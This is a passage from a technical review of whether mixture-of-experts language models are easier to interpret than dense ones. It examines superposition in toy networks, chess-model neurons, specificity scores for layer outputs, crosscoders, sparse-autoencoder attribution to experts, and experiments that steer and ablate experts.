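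### Toy models scored from their weights

Chaudhari and colleagues scored toy networks from their weights. Each network is trained to compress a list of numbers, one per feature, into a smaller hidden vector and then rebuild the list. In the main comparison, every network had 100 equally important features to store and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense network used all 20 dimensions together, while the MoE networks divided them among 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 with 2, or 20 with 1.

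To compare these networks, the researchers calculated

features per dimension = (1/N_A) Σ p_e ‖W^e‖² / m,

where N_A is the number of experts that run on each input, W^e is the weight matrix of expert e, ‖W^e‖² is the sum of its squared weights, and m is the number of dimensions per expert. A fully stored feature adds about 1 to the sum of squared weights and an ignored feature adds 0, so the sum roughly counts the features an expert stores. A result above 1 means superposition.

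The paper describes p_e in two incompatible ways, first as the probability that expert e is used and then as the expert's average gate weight. The probabilities add up to N_A, because N_A experts run on each input, while the gate weights add up to 1. Dividing by N_A therefore gives a proper average only if p_e is a probability. Suppose each of the 20 one-dimensional experts stores exactly one feature, and five experts run on each input. With probabilities of 0.25, the formula gives (1/5) × 20 × 0.25 = 1, which is correct. With average gate weights of 0.05, it gives 0.2, as if most of the dimensions were empty.

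This ambiguity could affect one of the paper's main findings, that superposition falls as the number of experts rises. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts run 1, 2 and 5 of them at a time. If the researchers used gate weights, they understated superposition by a factor of two in the 10-expert network and five in the 20-expert network, which could produce the trend by itself. The dense network also had more superposition than the four-expert network, and the ambiguity does not affect that comparison because the two definitions agree when only one expert runs.

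The three MoE networks run 25%, 20% and 25% of their experts and differ mainly in how finely they divide the same 20 dimensions. So even if the trend across them is real, it isn't a trend in routing sparsity. Herbst and colleagues' trend concerns the share of experts that run.

The researchers also calculated how much of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the direction of feature i and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has D_i = 1, and two equally strong features that share one dimension get 1/2 each. Added up over all features, the total was close to the number of dimensions in both dense and MoE networks. So both kinds of network fill their space equally well, but the dense one divides it among more features.

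The dense network's reconstruction was more accurate partly because it stored more features. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than the MoE networks' loss, however rare the features were. But the dense network also did more computation, since it used all 20 dimensions on every input while the MoE networks used only four or five.

In a second experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues matched the dense and MoE networks on active parameters instead. The networks had only two or three features, and the MoE networks ran one expert at a time. As a feature became rarer or more important, the dense networks switched abruptly between ignoring it, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. The MoE networks changed more gradually, and most of their experts had less superposition. But each extra expert also added dimensions. With three features and three one-dimensional experts, for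 example, the network can store every feature separately, so it doesn't need superposition, and neither would a dense network with three dimensions.

A third experiment measured how monosemantic the experts were in absolute terms. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. With standard random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically, 387 represented one, and 152 represented two or more. On average, each expert represented 0.7 features monosemantically in its ten dimensions.

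Where an expert did have one such feature, the router tended to send it inputs with that feature. The expert ran on 67% of inputs in which only that feature was active, compared with about 10% of all inputs. This fits the idea that routing helps experts represent particular features cleanly. But the experiment had no dense network, so it can't show whether a dense layer would have represented more or fewer features cleanly.

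### Chess neurons scored on every token

Yang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of neurons. They trained small language models on chess games written as text, and tested whether neurons represent the state of the board. They used 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the 12 types of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each property, they found the neuron and firing threshold with the highest F1. Coverage is the average of these best scores. Reconstruction is the F1 for rebuilding the whole board using only neurons that detect some property with a precision of at least 0.95.

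Yang and colleagues used the gated activations of all experts together, without discarding tokens. They trained the dense and MoE models on the same games, with the same number of active parameters. This table gives the scores for the dense model, a standard MoE model, and three other MoE designs. MoE-X, which Yang and colleagues designed, sets negative activations to zero and favours experts with few active neurons. Monet and PEER divide a layer into very many tiny experts.

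| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet (two versions) | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |

The standard MoE model beat the dense model on both scores, and selecting routed tokens cannot explain its lead. This is probably the best evidence that an MoE layer can be easier to interpret than a dense layer with the same number of active parameters.

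It is weaker evidence that routing makes individual neurons cleaner. The MoE layer had 16,384 neurons and the dense layer 4,096. Coverage takes the best neuron for each property, so a wider layer has more chances to score well. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues found that widening a dense layer to 8,192 neurons raised its coverage to 0.53, higher than that of any model in the table. The preliminary runs may differ from those in the table in other ways, but width alone could account for the standard MoE model's lead. Yang and colleagues may not disagree, since they recommend MoE layers partly as a way to widen a network with little extra compute.

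The router also contributes to these gated scores by preventing false alarms. Reconstruction is especially sensitive to this, because it uses only high-precision neurons.

The effect of the training method supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues made the main MoE-X model by upcycling a trained dense model. They also trained an MoE-X model from scratch and gave the dense model extra training for comparison.

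| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| Dense with continued training | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X upcycled from dense | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Extra training doesn't explain the whole lead, because upcycled MoE-X scored well above the dense model with continued training. MoE-X trained from scratch also beat the original dense model, but only by about 0.05 on reconstruction, compared with 0.17 for the upcycled pair. Yang and colleagues suggest that experts trained from scratch do worse because they are trained on only a fraction of the tokens. But with copied experts, a router could also raise gated scores without any change in the neurons. The paper doesn't report forced activations, which would help separate these explanations.

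Monet and PEER are evidence against the idea that more and smaller experts make neurons more monosemantic. Both scored below the dense model on coverage and reconstruction, even though their layers are divided into many more, smaller experts than the standard MoE model's eight. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how these models choose experts, which combines partial scores so that one expert's score depends on those of others. If they are right, the kind of routing matters at least as much as how sparse it is.

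The same researchers also labeled neurons automatically on ordinary English text and tested each label on 100 passages that activated the neuron and 100 that did not. The activating passages came equally from all ten bands of activation strength, so the test didn't depend on the top examples. The small MoE-X model did about as well as sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, and the medium one did better. This is stronger evidence for MoE-X than for MoE models in general, because most of them have neither its sparse activations nor its router.

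### The outputs of whole layers

Mankash and colleagues measured the readability of individual coordinates, their term for the entries of a layer's output vector. They compared dense and standard MoE models with a new design, Mixture of Wide Experts. Both MoE designs run 38 of 768 experts per token. Each selected expert can write to all 768 output coordinates in the standard design, but only to its own coordinate in the new one.

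To score a coordinate, the researchers took its strongest activation from each of 1,024 text sequences. A language model wrote a description based on the top 20 passages and then rated how well it fitted the next 20, which gives a raw score r between 0 and 1. Since a vague description can fit almost anything, the language model also rated a description borrowed from another coordinate on the same passages, giving a second score q. The final score, called specificity, is

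(r − q) / (1 − q).

The score is 0 if the coordinate's own description does no better than the borrowed one, and 1 if its own description fits perfectly. The researchers scored 1,900 coordinates from one trained model of each type, then repeated the test after randomly rotating the coordinates.

| Model | Raw score | Borrowed description | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
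| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The standard MoE model has the highest raw interpretability score of the three, but the borrowed descriptions fitted its passages nearly as well as the correct ones did. After correcting for this, the dense model leads the standard MoE model by 0.107 (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.184). The interval reflects variation across layers and coordinates but not between training runs. The dense model also led, by 0.388 to 0.193, in an earlier test on one layer of smaller models.

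Poor training doesn't explain the MoE model's lower score, because the standard MoE models predicted text better than the dense ones, with an average loss of 2.22 against 2.45.

This doesn't mean that the dense model has monosemantic coordinates. Rotation left its score unchanged, so its coordinates are no easier to describe than arbitrary directions in the same space, and the same is true of the standard MoE model. Only the new design lost much of its specificity after rotation, which suggests that its coordinates line up with recognisable patterns. Even for that design, the test uses only strong activations, so it gives little evidence about what a coordinate does the rest of the time.

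The dense model's lead also doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who studied the neurons inside experts. Suppose one expert has a neuron that responds only to LaTeX, another has a neuron that responds only to chess moves, and both neurons add to output coordinate 5. That coordinate then responds to both LaTeX and chess moves. Such mixing has many chances to occur in Mankash and colleagues' standard MoE model, where each layer has 6,144 expert neurons that write to the same 768 coordinates. An MoE model could therefore have cleaner neurons than a dense model and still have less readable outputs. Mankash and colleagues didn't score the neurons themselves.

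A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how well-sorted inputs can end up mixed in the output. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which made certain bits likely to be on in two separate bit strings. The model received one string and had to predict the other. It was not given the cause, but the researchers knew it and could check where the model represented it. The MoE models had 32 experts and ran four on each example.

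All three architectures predicted 97.8% of the bits correctly. Identifying one of 32 equally likely causes takes 3.47 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The choice of experts supplied 2.97 nats in the standard MoE models and 3.01 in the new design, so both routers had learned to sort examples by cause. But each coordinate in the standard MoE models responded to a broader mixture of causes than in the new design, and removing a group of four coordinates harmed predictions for more causes.

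So specialised routing doesn't guarantee that a layer keeps different concepts apart in its output. The experiment can't show whether the standard experts' neurons already mixed concepts, or whether the mixing happened when the layer added up the outputs of clean neurons.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, also compared layer outputs. They trained a dense and an MoE model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. To compare them, they used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and it counts as specific to one model if its vector for that model is much larger.

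In the third layer, the crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the MoE model. The authors conclude that the MoE model learned fewer but more specialised features. However, the MoE-specific features were active on a larger share of tokens than the shared features, while the dense-specific features were active on a smaller share. Specialised features would normally be active less often, so this looks more like evidence that the MoE model's features are less specialised.

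The counts are also hard to interpret. Many of the features classed as shared had quite different directions in the two models, and some had exactly opposite directions. The study didn't examine what the features meant, but recommended this for future work. Until somebody does it, this comparison doesn't favour either architecture.

### Tracing features back to experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, asked how many experts it takes to activate a feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features for each layer. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could divide the activation of any active feature i exactly between the experts:

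f_i = Σ g_j w_i · E_j(x) + b_i.

Here, w_i is the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, b_i is a constant, and g_j and E_j(x) are the gate weight and output of expert j. Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution. The researchers kept the positive contributions, converted them to shares, and averaged each expert's shares over a sample of 1.5 billion tokens. They called an expert dominant for a feature if its average share was at least 20% of the total across experts.

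Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, depending on the layer. Most of the others had two. Features with no dominant expert made up 4% to 14%.

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether this concentration arises because the router gives some experts larger gate weights than others. They ranked the eight active experts on each token. At layer 30, the largest gate weight averaged 0.231, but the largest contribution to a feature averaged 0.512. Discarding negative contributions removed only 1.29 of the eight experts on average, so they concluded that this was not the main cause of the difference.

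Some of this difference would occur by chance, because the largest of eight varying shares is usually well above the average. If all eight experts had equal gate weights and contributed random amounts from the same exponential distribution, the largest share would average 0.34. The figures for dominant experts are more convincing because they average each expert's share over many tokens. Chance variations then mostly cancel out, unless a feature is very rare.

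Dominance still depends on the router, because an expert can contribute only when it runs. If the router ranked the same expert first on every token with a certain feature, that expert's gate weight alone could give it a share of about 0.23 at layer 30, which is above the threshold. The result therefore describes the router and the experts together.

It also doesn't imply that one neuron represents one feature. At layer 30, the average expert dominated 9,170 features but had only 768 neurons, or about 12 features per neuron. The true ratio may be lower, because sparse autoencoders often split a single concept into several features. Still, we would expect numbers like these if experts store many features in superposition, and they are hard to reconcile with a dedicated neuron for every feature.

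Many experts nonetheless had a clear theme. GPT-5.5 classified 86.7% of the features sampled from one expert's set as being about Java development, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from other experts. Another expert combined algorithms with exercise and health, similar to the groupings of unrelated topics that Lasy and colleagues found when they studied routers.

The study has no dense control, so it is unclear how much of the concentration is specific to MoE models. A dense layer has no experts, but researchers could group its neurons and calculate each group's share of every feature in the same way. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) might make related comparisons easier because it provides sparse autoencoders for both dense and MoE Qwen models, all trained by one method. Some of its dictionaries for MoE models are wider, so a fair comparison would need dictionaries of similar width.

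### Intervening on experts

A stronger test of an expert's label is to change the expert and see whether the model's predictions change as expected from the label. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) did this with small models of 76 to 84 million parameters. Each model had 8,192 single-neuron experts across eight layers, so testing an expert also tests a neuron.

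They first looked at which words each expert's output weights make more likely. This method uses only the weights, so the choice of tokens can't affect it. They inspected the top ten words for every expert and judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists, for example in European capitals or words such as "before" and "earlier". They described 65% as moderately polysemantic. The others mostly turned one kind of word into another or handled very common words and stray symbols.

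These figures seem to conflict with their claim that such experts are "monosemantic by construction". A one-neuron expert reads along one direction and writes along another, but several concepts can still share a direction. If even one-neuron experts are mostly polysemantic, sparse routing does not guarantee monosemantic neurons.

The interventions suggest that the labels of some specialists are accurate. The router in these models places tokens and experts in a shared space and picks the experts at the smallest angle to the token. The researchers could therefore steer a token by moving it towards an expert. Steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, and the probability rose on 98% of them. For place names, the median rise was 56% across 39 prompts.

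Blocking a single expert lowered the probability of time words by 34% in one test and of place names by 23% in another, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely activated those experts on the test prompts.

Rewriting the output weights of the place-name expert lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. This is the most relevant result for monosemanticity, because editing a polysemantic expert should also affect prompts about its other concepts. The lack of side effects is therefore some evidence that the expert is monosemantic, but the control prompts might not have included any other concepts it handles.

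Steering also worked in a model with an ordinary linear router, so these effects don't require the special geometry. The steering results are evidence that some experts have the functions their labels describe. But Ternovtsii and Bilak ran no dense control, and other researchers have steered dense models too, so the results don't show whether a dense network of the same size has fewer neurons that do what their labels describe.

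Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether routing statistics can predict how much an expert matters. They tested OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite using four statistics: how often an expert runs, its average gate weight when it does, and the average size and the variability of its activations. For each statistic, they sampled 200 token positions in each of five layers per model. At each position, they removed the highest-ranked active expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one, and compared the increases in loss.

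None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model met the criteria for a reliable effect, and all average differences were below 0.23 standard deviations. A further test ranked experts by their gate weight on the particular token. This ranking predicted the effect of removing an expert only in OLMoE's last layer, where the difference was 0.231 standard deviations.

The contrast between these results is less sharp than the paper suggests. The variability of activations in the last layer of the Qwen model had an effect of about 0.22, nearly as large, and passed one of the two statistical tests but failed the other. Across the 60 combinations, the effects had no consistent direction. The four statistics therefore seem to be poor predictors, even if some have small effects in particular layers.

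One reason is that most experts hardly matter on a given token. Removing up to seven of OLMoE's eight active experts at a single layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats in the layers tested among the first ten, an increase in perplexity of under 9%. The effect was larger in the last layer, where removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, a 54% increase in perplexity.

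Engmann and colleagues had no dense control either, and they removed only experts that the router had selected, so they did not test how experts respond to other tokens. But their results qualify the argument for testing on routed tokens, which is that an expert affects the model only on those tokens. In OLMoE's earlier layers, most experts have little effect on the prediction even on the tokens routed to them. So the expert with the best LaTeX neuron could contribute very little to how the model writes LaTeX.
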